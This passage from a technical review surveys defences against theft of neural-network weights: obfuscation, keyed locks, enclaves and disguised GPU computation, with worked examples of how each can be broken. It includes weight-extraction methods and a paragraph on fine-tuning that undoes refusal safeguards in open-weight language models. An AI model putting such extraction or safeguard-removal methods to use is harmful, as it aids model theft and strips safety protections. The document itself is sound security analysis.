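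The shuffled dump may also be easier to reorder than the huge number of possible orders suggests. A full dump still contains the GPU's page tables, which give the right order. An attacker without them might recover the order by matching the private model's pages to those of its public base model. Each page holds about a million two-byte weights, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so each private page should closely resemble one page of the public model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8,000 pages, so comparing every private page with every public page would take 64 million comparisons, which a server could manage. Jain and colleagues' attacker tried different orders without comparing pages with a public model, so how well this would work is unknown.

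### Removing decoys by simplifying and tracing

Compilers routinely delete *dead code*, meaning calculations whose results the program never uses. An analyst can do the same to a neural network by tracing the connections backwards from its answer and deleting every layer that doesn't contribute to it. If an owner served Amalgam's padded network and used only the real sub-network's answer, this method would remove all the decoys at once.

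Some decoys feed into the model's output but don't change it. An analyst can find these from their weights. A layer whose weights are all zero adds nothing, and a layer with ones on the diagonal of its weight matrix and zeros elsewhere passes its input on unchanged. Duplicate neurons have the same incoming weights, so the analyst can merge them and add up their output weights. These simplifications would undo several of NeurObfuscator's changes, and ordinary compilers already make some of this kind to save time.

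DynaMO's dummy layers look harder to remove, because they do necessary work. But a dummy layer that only scales its input has the same number all along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which is very unusual in a trained layer. An analyst can multiply that number into a neighbouring layer and delete the dummy. In the earlier example, combining the two steps removes the disguise completely:

- Original: 5 × (3x + 2) + 1 = 15x + 11
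- Disguised: 2.5 × (6x + 4) + 1 = **15x + 11**

An analyst can't combine steps like this across a ReLU, so most layers of a real network stay separate and may keep their unfamiliar scale. The copy still works, and an analyst who wants tidier weights can rescale each layer to a standard size and adjust the next one to match.

*Tracing* means recording what a program does as it runs. It works even when the code is too tangled to read, because the processor still has to carry out the real steps in a workable order. FlatD hides which block of code comes next from someone reading the file, but a recording of one run shows it. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but didn't build, a defence that makes the program's jumps depend on a fingerprint of its own code, so that inserting recording instructions would probably crash it. This check wouldn't detect a provider recording the program from the hypervisor,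 which can be done without changing the code.

Huang and colleagues list an open problem for all obfuscation of phone models. Whenever an authorised user runs the model, the protected parts have to combine into the original function, which exposes information an attacker can use to recover the model. A cloud provider is especially well placed to do this because it can run the model as often as it likes, on inputs of its choice, and pause it at any point.

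### When raising the cost is still useful

Jain and colleagues say they aim to make rebuilding a model harder rather than to guarantee secrecy. They count a defence as successful if rebuilding the model would take more effort than training an equivalent one independently. This standard is reasonable but demanding. If a model cost millions of dollars to train, undoing the disguise would have to cost millions too. The experiments don't come close to showing this for a provider with full software access, because they mostly measure how existing tools perform, not what a skilled team could do after studying the defence.

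The owner also pays for a disguise as long as the model runs, while the provider has to remove it only once. If a model costs $10 million a year to run, a disguise that makes it 2% slower adds about $200,000 a year. Once somebody has written a tool to remove the disguise, as Zhou and colleagues did for phone models, removing it from the next model may take only minutes.

Obfuscation makes more sense against attackers who have little time or limited access. A customer on the same server may be able to measure the model only briefly, and a thief with a raw memory dump may be unable to go back for the page tables. Someone who collects models from thousands of phone apps may skip any that an automatic tool can't open. A dishonest employee of the provider may be able to take one file but not experiment on the running service without colleagues noticing.

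A disguise can also help when the secret loses its value quickly. If the disguise takes a month to undo and the owner replaces the model every three months, it protects each model for a third of its useful life. But that holds only if the owner changes the method each time, because otherwise the provider can reuse its tools on the new model.

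## Can a copied model be made useless without a key?

A provider that copies every part of a disguised model, as described in the previous section, has a working model. A *locked* model, however, gives bad answers in its stored form. The owner changes the weights and keeps secret the key needed to correct the answers. The key may be a random number, a list of original weights or even a set of images.

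A locked model is an ordinary network that anyone can load and run, unlike an encrypted file. Some locks correct the model piece by piece as it runs. Researchers designed most of these locks for phones and other edge devices.

### Passport layers

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, introduced *passports* to settle disputes over forged watermarks, but one version also works as a lock. It changes the network's normalisation layers, which multiply each channel by a scale factor and add a shift. A network normally stores these numbers. A passport layer calculates them from the preceding layer's filters, W, and secret data, P:

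- Scale factor: γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ)
- Shift: β = Avg(W ∗ P_β)

The symbol ∗ means sliding the filters across the passport, and Avg averages the results. Take a filter with weights (2, −1) and a passport so small that there is only one result to average:

- Right passport (3, 2): the scale factor is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4, so a value of 10 becomes 40
- Wrong passport (1, 4): the scale factor is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, so a value of 10 becomes **−20**, which ReLU turns into zero

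The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photos in ten categories. With the right passport, a ResNet-18 classifier was 94.62% accurate, compared with 94.85% for an ordinary one. With random passports, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. Calculating the scale factors made the network about 10% slower.

In the other two versions, the owner keeps the passport as proof of ownership and gives customers a model that runs without it, so a copy also works without it.

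### Scrambling all the weights or only a few

*Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) encrypts each weight with a different key, generated from a master key. It flips the weight's bits wherever the key has a 1, then replaces the result using a fixed substitution table. The models were as accurate as before with the right master key, but on average did no better than guessing with 100 random wrong keys.

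Deep-Lock unlocks the weights again for every query. The delay was noticeable but manageable for the largest network tested, which had 1.25 million weights. Unlocking Qwen 3 30B would take 30 billion table lookups per query.

Another approach is to rearrange the weights. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024), a survey, describes a scheme called ChaoW that scrambles a network's filters using a chaotic formula. Users buy the key, and the network gives wrong answers until the key reverses the scrambling, unlike a function-preserving shuffle, which leaves the answers unchanged.

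An owner can also ruin a model by changing very few weights. *AdvParams* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) repeatedly finds the weight that most affects the network's error and changes it to increase that error. In one case, changing 23 weights was enough. Accuracy on three image collections fell from between 91% and 95% to 10.36%, 10.86% and 6.94%. The key lists the positions of the altered weights and the amounts added, so an authorised user can subtract those amounts to restore the originals.

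*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) keeps the key inside an enclave. It alters important weights whose original values are all close to one number, so the enclave has to store only the weights' positions and that number. In a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, altering 275 of them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.07% to 10.00%, and the enclave's corrections restored the original accuracy. Altering 275 randomly chosen weights lowered accuracy only to about 91%.

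### KeyObf

*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes KeyObf, the most recent of these locks, which needs no enclave. It is meant for models that an owner delivers to other people's devices and servers, and it builds on DynaMO's method of scaling one layer's weights and compensating for it later.

For a chain of layers without ReLU in between, the owner multiplies the first layer's weights by a factor α. Every bias (the constant that a layer adds) must also be multiplied by α until a later layer divides the factor out. Suppose that a model has three steps, y = 2x + 1, z = 3y + 4 and a final answer of 5z + 6, and that α is 0.2:

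- Original, for x = 1: y = 3, z = 13, and the answer is 5 × 13 + 6 = 71
- First step, with weight and bias scaled: 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.6
- Second step, with only the bias scaled: 3 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.6
- Third step, with the weight divided by 0.2: 25 × 2.6 + 6 = **71**

If a ReLU6 follows the scaled layers, the owner has to scale down and correct the result afterwards, as in DynaMO.

Up to this point, anyone could run the model. KeyObf turns the disguise into a lock by splitting the *recovery coefficient*, 1/α, into two factors. One stays in the model and the other is the key:

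- Recovery coefficient: 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5
- Key factor: 20
- Factor stored in the model: 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25
- Third step without the key: 5 × 0.25 × 2.6 + 6 = 9.25
- Third step with the key: 5 × 0.25 × 20 × 2.6 + 6 = **71**

A real model has many such factors. The owner generates them from a master key and encrypts the list separately for each user, in a small credential file that only that user's key can open. The owner can therefore add a user without changing the model. However, every file contains the same factors, so one leaked list unlocks everybody's copy. Song and colleagues leave revoking keys to future work.

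In tests on six image classifiers with 100 categories, models protected by KeyObf averaged 71.38% accuracy with the right key, compared with 71.39% before protection. Average running time rose 88%, from 208.65 to 391.31 milliseconds, and more than doubled for ResNet56. Almost all of the increase came from the disguise, since the same scheme without the key factors took 390.01 milliseconds.

The software normally refuses to run the model without a valid credential. The researchers didn't rely on this check, because somebody who controls the machine may be able to remove it. When they bypassed the check, the version without key factors worked normally, while the full version gave invalid outputs.

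They also tried to find the missing factors by trial and error on ResNet56. The simulated attacker knew how many factors there were and that each was between 10 and 50. It could try up to 2,000 combinations and measure the error of each on 100 labelled images. An attempt succeeded if the model regained 90% of its original accuracy:

| Number of key factors | Successful attempts | Average accuracy recovered |
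|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 71.1% |
| 10 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
| 22 | 1 of 3 | 63.9% |
| 44 | 0 of 3 | 52.6% |
| 88 | 0 of 3 | 7.2% |
| 352 | 0 of 3 | 1.9% |

The row for one factor gives the result of a grid search that took only 53 tries. Using a separate factor for every channel, as KeyObf does by default, defeats this kind of search. But the attacker didn't need exact values, because in this version of the model all the factors could be about 3% too high or nearly 5% too low before accuracy fell below the threshold.

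### What the provider sees when the key is used

KeyObf's protection depends on authorised users being *semi-honest*, which means they may study the model out of curiosity or to compete with its owner, but they follow the rules and don't deliberately share their keys. A provider that runs the model needs the key, so it counts as an authorised user. If it is willing to steal the model, it can copy the key as well.

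A provider with full software access can read KeyObf's factors from memory without the key file, because KeyObf decrypts them before the calculation starts. Deep-Lock has a similar weakness. Alam and Mukhopadhyay designed it to unlock the weights for each query, because ordinary licence checks leave the unlocked program in memory, where someone can steal it. But every weight is still unlocked at some point during a query, and the master key must also be on the machine.

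Passports are even easier to bypass. The scale factors depend on the filters and the passport but not on the user's image, so they are the same for every query. A provider can record them once and store them in ordinary normalisation layers. Its copy then runs without a passport and avoids the 10% delay.

NNSplitter does better because the provider can't directly read the key inside the enclave. Most of the network still runs outside, however, so the provider can compare a layer's output before and after the enclave corrects it. Suppose that a neuron's true weights are (2, −1), the locked weights are (8, −1) and the input is (1, 1):

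- Output before correction: 8 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 7
- Output after correction: 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1
- Difference per unit of the first input: **−6**, so the true first weight is 8 − 6 = 2

This works if the corrected value leaves the enclave before ReLU changes it. If several weights are altered, the provider would need several inputs, but it can run as many as it likes. Zhou and colleagues assume that an attacker extracts the stored model, and they don't test one who watches the corrections.

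A lock therefore protects stored copies of a model much better than running ones. It could stop someone who steals a backup, or an employee of the provider who takes the model file but can't get the key. Ordinary file encryption does this too, and can also hide the architecture. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021) objects that an encrypted model can be stolen once somebody decrypts it, but most locks have the same problem.

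The owner could refuse to release the key until attestation proves that the model is running in a genuine enclave. The enclave then protects the running model, and the lock mainly reduces how much has to fit inside. That is useful for NNSplitter, which assumes that phones offer only about 10 MB of protected memory.

### Restoring accuracy without the key

Someone who has only the locked file can try to repair it by fine-tuning, but the result depends heavily on how the lock works. Alam and Mukhopadhyay cite an earlier scheme, HPNN, which ties a model to a key built into a chip. With 10% of the original training data, an attacker could raise an HPNN-locked model's accuracy to 78.53% on CIFAR-10 and 82.43% on a collection of clothing images. When Alam and Mukhopadhyay fine-tuned their own locked models with the same share of the data, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing.

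Deep-Lock's scrambled weights are a bad starting point for training, but a thief could discard them and train a new network with the same architecture on the same data, which should do better than guessing. The lock would still have worked, because the thief would have gained nothing from the stolen weights.

NNSplitter leaves nearly all the correct weights in the file, 99.997% of them in a test on VGG-11. Fine-tuning that model with 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data (5,000 images) raised its accuracy from 10.78% to 48.75%, still far below the original 92.39%. Cutting off unusually large weights also left accuracy below 50%. But because so few weights are wrong, a method designed to find them might work much better. If the owner started from a public base model, comparing the two models could also expose the wrong weights.

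Xue and colleagues report accuracy as low as 17.64% after fine-tuning, pruning and an attack by someone who knew their method. That is the result most favourable to the lock, but an owner would need to know the highest accuracy an attacker reached.

Passports looked strong in early tests. Fan and colleagues gave the attacker all the training data and let it search for new scale factors and shifts while the other weights stayed fixed. The attacker reached at most 84% accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network and 70% on another. *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection* (2020) also reports that the forging attacks known at the time failed.

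*Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) then introduced a much better attack. Scale factors rarely change sign during training, which had been the main obstacle. The attack puts a small extra network in front of each group of scale factors, giving training more ways to move them past zero. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, it restored a ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers to 92.11% accuracy, compared with 94.81% with the real passport.

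The attack needed little data. With 1,000 images, a simpler network reached 84.22% accuracy, compared with its original 90.20%. The attacker didn't need the owner's images either. In another test, 2,000 similar images that the owner hadn't used restored a model to 85.67%, and 10,000 restored it to 92.17%, less than one percentage point below the original. On a harder task with about 250 categories, the restored model remained nearly eight points below the original.

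Chen and colleagues suggest hiding the positions of the passport layers with a secret key, or tying the passport to the values passing through the network instead of to its weights. *Steganographic Passport* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2024) takes up the second idea. It also calculates the owner's signature from the passport with a one-way hash, so a forger would have to find a passport that produces the right signature. This defends against false claims of ownership, but it doesn't lock the customer's copy, which runs without the passport.

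*CHIP* (Xu, Cui and Chang, 2025) combines the hash with a lock that makes a model inaccurate without the right passport. It uses a *chameleon hash*, which lets only the holder of a secret key find different inputs that give the same result. The owner can therefore issue many passports that all match one signature, each with its own slightly different model. In a test with five users, every model worked normally with its own passport, but accuracy fell below 21% with any other user's.

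For models in the cloud, Xu and colleagues use the passport only as a login token. They assume the model's owner fully controls the service, and recommend running the faster version of the network, which needs no passport. A provider that controls the machine could skip the login.

KeyObf may also be vulnerable to Chen's attack, because both locks hide numbers that multiply whole channels. Song and colleagues tested an attacker who could only try combinations and see the resulting error. A provider that had extracted the locked network could calculate how changing each of the 352 factors would affect the error in a single backward pass, just as an attacker with the weights can do for the pixels of an image. Nobody appears to have tried this on KeyObf, so the failed searches are weak evidence that it would resist such an attack.

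These experiments also limit the attacker to a small share of the training data. A provider that already hosts a working version of the model can use distillation instead. Independent tests of such locks are fairly scarce. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on models that run on edge devices. About half of the defences dealt with theft and related misuse, but only about a quarter of the attack papers did.

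### Making a stolen model hard to retrain

Some owners may accept that a copy will work and try to stop the thief from adapting it to other uses. *Non-transferable learning*, proposed by Lixu Wang and colleagues in 2022, adds a penalty during training so that the model gives right answers on the owner's kind of data and wrong answers on another kind. In one variant, the model gives right answers only when the image contains a secret patch, which acts as a key.

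The barrier proved easy to weaken. Hong, Shen and Liu (2024), in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, distorted 10% of the owner's training images in various ways and trained the model to give the same answers as before. They reported improvements of up to about 72% on the blocked data, without using any examples of that kind.

*Non-fine-tunable learning* is designed to resist an attacker who does have such examples. In *SOPHON* (2024), Deng, Pang and colleagues simulate fine-tuning on a forbidden task, then change the model's starting weights so that the simulated fine-tuning performs poorly. They alternate this with normal training to preserve the model's performance on the owner's task. Fine-tuning the protected models for the forbidden task took about as much effort as training a new model, or more. But the owner has to choose the forbidden tasks in advance, and a provider may want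 to use the model for a different one.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to language models, aiming to keep them refusing harmful requests, or ignorant of dangerous subjects, after an attacker fine-tuned them. The safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in many of the paper's tests. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that modest changes to the attacker's training settings could undo the protection, and a provider can try many settings on a copy without anyone noticing.

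Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has given more durable results. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with text related to biological weapons. Their 6.9-billion-weight models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. That is 300 times as much text as in the short fine-tuning run described earlier, but still very little compared with a model's original training. The method suits subjects the owner's customers don't need. It can't stop a provider from using a stolen model for the owner's line of business, because the skills customers pay for have to be in the weights.

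## Is it enough to keep some layers inside an enclave?

The most direct way to use an enclave is to put the whole model in it. A provider that can't see inside can only attempt black-box extraction. PRIVADO, the system by Grover and colleagues described in the first section, works this way. So does MLCapsule, which lets customers run a company's model offline on their own machines but stops them from reading it.

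Early enclaves were too small and too slow for most models. Programs could use about 93 MB of SGX's 128 MB, while VGG16's 138 million weights take up 552 MB at four bytes each. When a program needs more memory than the enclave has, the computer must encrypt some of the data, move it to ordinary memory and fetch it back later, which slows the program. These enclaves also couldn't include a GPU.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TEESlice*, measured the cost on a desktop computer. These are the speeds for a version of VGG16:

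- Whole model in the enclave: 1.55 images per second
- Same processor without the enclave: 11.22 images per second
- GPU without the enclave: **103.10 images per second**

The enclave made the processor about seven times slower, and not using the GPU slowed computation by another factor of nine. Some newer server GPUs have their own isolation, but one of them, NVIDIA's H100, cost about $30,000 in June 2024, while a fast consumer GPU cost less than $2,000.

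Researchers therefore looked for ways to keep only part of the model in the enclave and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. Most of the designs that protect the model, rather than the user's data, are meant for phones and other edge devices.

### Choosing what to shield

DarkneTZ keeps the last layers in the enclave because experiments suggested they reveal the most about which records were in the training data. Serdab keeps the first layers, whose outputs still resemble the user's image. Magnitude keeps the largest weights because adding noise to a small number of weights can badly damage a model. SOTER keeps a random selection of layers and multiplies the weights of the others by a secret number.

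Dividing a model between an enclave and a GPU creates a new leak, because data has to pass between them. A provider that sees a shielded layer's inputs and its outputs before ReLU can calculate the weights, as with NNSplitter's corrections. For a neuron with 512 inputs, 512 sufficiently different examples are enough. If the enclave holds several layers in a row, the provider can instead train a substitute for them on their inputs and outputs.

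### Slalom's blinded inputs

Slalom, by Tramèr and Boneh, hides the data that passes to the GPU. The GPU does the matrix multiplications, and the enclave does the non-linear steps, such as ReLU, which make up about 1.5% of the arithmetic.

Before sending an input to the GPU, the enclave rounds it to whole numbers, adds random noise and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. It already has the layer's output for the noise alone, and subtracts this from the GPU's answer. Take a neuron with weights (2, 3), an input of (4, 5), noise of (60, 98) and the prime 101:

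- Blinded input: (64, 103), which becomes (64, 2)
- GPU's answer: 2 × 64 + 3 × 2 = 134, which becomes 33
- Output for the noise alone: 2 × 60 + 3 × 98 = 414, which becomes 10
- Enclave's result: 33 − 10 = **23**, the same as 2 × 4 + 3 × 5

The provider can't learn anything about the input from the blinded values the GPU receives, because every blinded value is equally likely whatever the input is. This is true only if the enclave uses new noise for each input. Otherwise, the provider could subtract one blinded input from another, which would cancel the noise and leave the difference between the two real inputs.

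The enclave can also check the GPU's work without repeating it. It multiplies each of the layer's outputs by a random number, adds up the results, and compares the total with one calculated from the inputs and a list of numbers prepared in advance. For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of weights, this takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

But the GPU still has the unencrypted weights. In the example, it can't calculate 134 without the 2 and the 3. Everyone knows how ReLU works, so a provider that copies the weights from the GPU and knows the architecture has the whole model. Slalom was designed to protect users' data from the server, and it does that well, but it doesn't hide a model.

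### MazeNet

MazeNet, which Shanker and colleagues built for public clouds, is designed to hide the weights that leave the enclave. It splits the model into consecutive parts that run alternately in enclaves and on ordinary processors, always starting and ending in an enclave. In the VGG16 version, only layers 1, 11 and 22 run in enclaves, and the other layers form two parts that run on ordinary processors.

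MazeNet hides each outsourced part among fake neurons and adds entire fake layers. The information about which outputs are real stays inside the enclaves, which discard the rest. Because the outsourced parts include the non-linear steps, much less data has to move in and out of the enclaves. Processing one image with VGG16 transfers about 10 MB, compared with 86 MB if only the matrix multiplications are outsourced.

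The security argument is that a provider is unlikely to guess which outputs are real. If an outsourced part has N outputs, there are 2^N − 1 possible sets of real ones. With ten outputs, a random guess has a 1 in 1,023 chance of being right. Shanker and colleagues didn't test any attack, though, and instead of guessing, a provider could change one output at a time and see whether the model's final answer changes, much as the tool for phone models found dummy layers. Ten outputs would take about ten tests. The provider could then trace the connections back from the real outputs to the real neurons.

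MazeNet makes the provider sign the inputs and outputs of every outsourced part, and later recalculates a random sample to catch tampering. This audit might expose these tests, but only after the provider had learned which outputs were real. The argument also depends on the provider not knowing the model's architecture, but the provider probably would know it if the owner started from a public base model.

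MazeNet classified up to 30 times as many images per second as a model running entirely in an enclave when the model was VGG16, but only twice as many when it was DenseNet201. The wait for a single answer fell from 3 seconds to 0.6 with VGG16 and didn't improve with the other two models. These comparisons favour MazeNet, which used three desktop computers and a 36-core server, while the enclave-only model had one desktop. The decoys increased the total arithmetic by a factor of five to eight, and the owner of a hosted model would have to pay for the extra computation.

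### Filling the gaps from a public model

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) applies the same test to DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude, SOTER and a design that disguises the weights it sends to the GPU. The attacker owns the device and sees everything outside the enclave, much like a cloud provider.

The attacker starts with a public model that has the same architecture as the protected model, or an equivalent one, and copies the exposed layers or weights into it. Only the shielded parts still have their public values. The attacker then queries the protected model, which returns a label without a confidence score, and trains the combined model on the answers. The attacker can make fewer queries than 1% of the number of training images, or fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10.

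The researchers used five image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19) and four image collections. CIFAR-10 and STL10 have 10 categories, CIFAR-100 has 100, and UTKFace consists of face photos labelled by race. They configured each defence as its designers had recommended. As a baseline, they ran the same attack against a model kept entirely in the enclave, so the attacker had only the public model and the answers. The table shows how accurate the stolen copies of ResNet18 were:

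| What the enclave held | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.6% | 70.1% | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 93.9% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 84.7% |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 89.9% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 65.0% |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 92.6% | 79.3% | 80.8% | 76.4% |
| Whole model (black-box baseline) | 19.9% | 15.4% | 21.7% | 45.4% |

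These four defences achieved very little against this attacker. Across AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, copies of the partly shielded models were on average 3.8 to 4 times as accurate as the black-box copies, compared with 4.3 times for copies of unprotected models.

DarkneTZ, for example, shields the last layer, which in a ResNet18 with ten categories has only 5,130 of the model's roughly 11 million weights and biases. The attacker already has all the others, which were also trained on the owner's data, so a few hundred of the model's answers are enough to train a good replacement. Shielding other layers works little better, because the public model supplies a reasonable first version of whatever is missing. DarkneTZ and Magnitude tested their defences only against attackers who didn't start from a public model.

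The black-box figures are probably too low for a cloud provider, which may be able to send far more than 500 queries.

### How much has to go inside

An owner could put more of the model in the enclave. Zhang and colleagues tried this and measured how much of the model's arithmetic had to move inside before the attack did no better than the black-box baseline. For the same three models, the average was 82% when they shielded layers starting from the end, 95% when they started from the beginning, 91% when they chose by weight size and 95% when they chose at random.

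At that point, there is little reason to divide the model. Suppose that an enclave is 30 times slower than a GPU, a figure the researchers take from earlier work. Ignoring the time for moving data, a model that takes 1 second on the GPU would take:

- Whole model in the enclave: 30 seconds
- 82% in the enclave: 0.82 × 30 + 0.18 × 1 = **24.8 seconds**

Results also varied widely around the averages. With AlexNet, shielding the last 39% of the arithmetic was enough for STL10 and UTKFace, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 required shielding the whole model. With ResNet34, shielding large weights required running only 5% of the arithmetic in the enclave for UTKFace, but 100% for STL10. No fixed rule was both safe and efficient, so an owner would have to attack each new model to find out how much to shield. Even then, a better attack might later make that amount insufficient.

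Shielding the last layers worked better for DarkneTZ's original purpose, protecting the training data. Moving about 17% of the arithmetic into the enclave was enough, on average, to make membership inference no better than guessing. This is still much more than in the recommended setting, which shields a single layer.

### Training the private part separately

All these defences divide the model after training. By then, the owner's data has influenced every layer, so any layer left outside the enclave leaks some information about that data. TEESlice, by Zhang and colleagues, divides the model before training.

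The owner starts with a public base model and keeps its weights fixed. Small extra layers, called slices, run alongside it and feed their results into it, and the owner trains only the slices on the private data. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the layer it accompanies. The owner begins with many slices, then repeatedly removes the least important and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within about 1% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's.

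When the model runs, the slices and the non-linear steps stay in the enclave. The GPU does the public model's matrix multiplications on inputs blinded as in Slalom. Slalom's weakness doesn't matter here, because the weights on the GPU are public. The blinding is still needed to stop the provider from working out the slices from their inputs and outputs.

The attack on TEESlice produced copies of ResNet18 that were 31.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 10.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 19.9% and 15.4% for the black-box baseline. Across the three models, the copies were 1.23 times as accurate as the baseline's. Zhang and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and a fully enclosed model with up to 30,000 queries on CIFAR-100.

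In the follow-up by Li and colleagues, only 3.4% of the arithmetic had to run in the enclave, averaged over all five models. The slices and their working data needed at most 64 MB. The protected models processed 40 to 86 images per second, above the researchers' real-time target of 30. VGG16 on CIFAR-10 processed 73 images per second, compared with 1.55 when the whole model ran in the enclave. ResNet18 gained less, processing 64 images per second compared with 289 on an unprotected GPU. A faster GPU would hardly help, since the GPU accounted for 3% of the running time.

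Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.34% of the original figure, leaving out AlexNet, which improved because the public model was better. In that average, gains on other tasks made up for larger losses on CIFAR-100, where ResNet18 fell from 79.9% to 76.8% and ResNet34 from 81.0% to 76.5%. An earlier system, eNNclave, also left only public layers outside the enclave but put all the private training into the last layer. It lost 34% on average, which suggests that slices throughout the network are worth the extra complexity.

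These speeds don't include the preparation that blinding requires. Somebody has to calculate each layer's output for the noise in advance, which takes about as much arithmetic as running the layer, and every query needs new noise. The provider's GPU can't do this, because it would then know the noise. A phone's enclave might do it while the phone is idle, but a busy server has little idle time. If the owner does it, the owner needs enough computing power to run most of the model, which is what it was renting from the provider. The paper's reviewers worried that heavy use could exhaust the supply of noise. The researchers replied that the owner could send a new batch whenever the supply ran low, but this doesn't reduce the total work.

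### What carries over to large language models

TEESlice's basic idea suits language models well because many owners already fine-tune a public base model with LoRA, and the small corrections LoRA trains can serve as the slices.

Li and colleagues tested this on four vision transformers, which are image models with the same main kinds of layers as language models. The remaining slices needed only about 0.09% of the arithmetic, and accuracy hardly changed. This test measured accuracy and computation on image classification, not resistance to theft, although they describe it as protecting large language models. They tested theft on text with BART, a small language model by current standards, which they trained for three classification tasks. Stolen copies averaged 55.5% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the black-box baseline and 81.5% without protection.

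Blinding is harder in a language model because of *attention*, the step that lets the model relate each word to the others. Attention multiplies two values that both depend on the user's text, so the enclave would have to blind both. Suppose that the values are 3 and 4, and the noise is 10 and 20:

- GPU's answer: (3 + 10) × (4 + 20) = 312
- Amount to subtract: 3 × 20 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 20 = 300
- Result: 312 − 300 = **12**, the same as 3 × 4

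Only the last part of the subtraction, 10 × 20, is available in advance. The other two parts depend on the text, and calculating them takes at least as much work as the original multiplication. Li and colleagues propose replacing some of the attention steps with simpler ones that multiply only by fixed weights. They acknowledge that replacing them all would make the model much worse, so they use training to choose which ones to replace.

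Supplying noise also becomes a bigger problem, because a language model runs once for every token it generates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix multiplications by fixed weights produce about 1.4 million numbers per token, and the enclave needs a precalculated correction for each. An owner who supplied these corrections, at four bytes each, would have to send about 2.75 GB for a 500-token answer.

An owner who trained a language model from scratch can't use TEESlice, because the model has no public part to leave on the GPU. The attack by Zhang and colleagues would also be harder, because the provider would have no closely related public model to use in place of the hidden layers. But the provider would still have every exposed layer, and could train replacements for the hidden ones on many more of the model's answers than the test allowed. Recent designs for on-device language models mostly try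 to protect the exposed layers too, by disguising their weights before the GPU receives them, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*.

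## Can an untrusted GPU compute safely on disguised weights?

TEESlice keeps the private weights in the enclave and leaves only public ones on the GPU. Other schemes disguise the private weights, send them to the GPU too, and correct the results in the enclave. Researchers designed nearly all of these schemes for phones and other edge devices.

Take a layer with two neurons, whose weights are (3, −1) and (1, 2). The enclave multiplies the first neuron's weights by 2 and the second's by 5, then swaps the neurons:

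- Weights on the GPU: (5, 10) and (6, −2)
- GPU's answers for the input (1, 1): 15 and 4
- Enclave's correction: swap the answers back to get 4 and 15, then divide by 2 and 5
- Result: **2 and 3**, the same as 3 − 1 and 1 + 2

Unlike the function-preserving transformations in the first section, this disguise changes the outputs, so a copy of the GPU's weights is useless by itself. In the security-boundary paper by Zhou and colleagues, an image classifier with 100 categories was about 90% accurate with its real weights. With each of six disguises, its accuracy was between 0.9% and 1.9%.

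The correction must take much less computation than running the layer inside the enclave. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, undoing the scaling takes 4,096 divisions per token, while the GPU does 16.8 million multiplications. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights much better, but Zhou and colleagues point out that removing the effect of those numbers would take as much work as the original multiplication. Practical schemes therefore use disguises with a simple structure, which the attacks exploit.

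### Scaling and reordering

SOTER disguises the weights with a secret number, and the enclave divides the GPU's results by that number. ShadowNet, which protects image models on phones, shuffles the filters and gives each its own scaling factor. TSQP combines scaling with quantisation. TransLinkGuard, which is designed for language models and similar networks, reorders the weights differently in each layer, so the enclave has to rearrange the data between layers.

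A disguise like this fails if the GPU also sees the real data. In the example, the GPU returns 15 and 4, and the enclave then sends it 2 and 3 as the next layer's input (ReLU leaves positive numbers alone). For the input (2, 1), the GPU would return 20 and 10 and then receive 5 and 4. Only one pairing gives the same ratios both times:

- First answer: 15 ÷ 3 = 5 and 20 ÷ 4 = 5
- Second answer: 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and 10 ÷ 5 = 2

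The provider now knows the scaling factors and the order, without needing a public base model. ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard prevent this comparison by adding noise to data before the GPU receives it, as Slalom does.

### Reusing the noise

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) measured how long an Intel SGX enclave takes to calculate a layer's output for fresh noise. For Llama 3 8B, it took more than 70 milliseconds per layer. A user who sent a 128-token prompt would wait 187 seconds for the first token of the answer.

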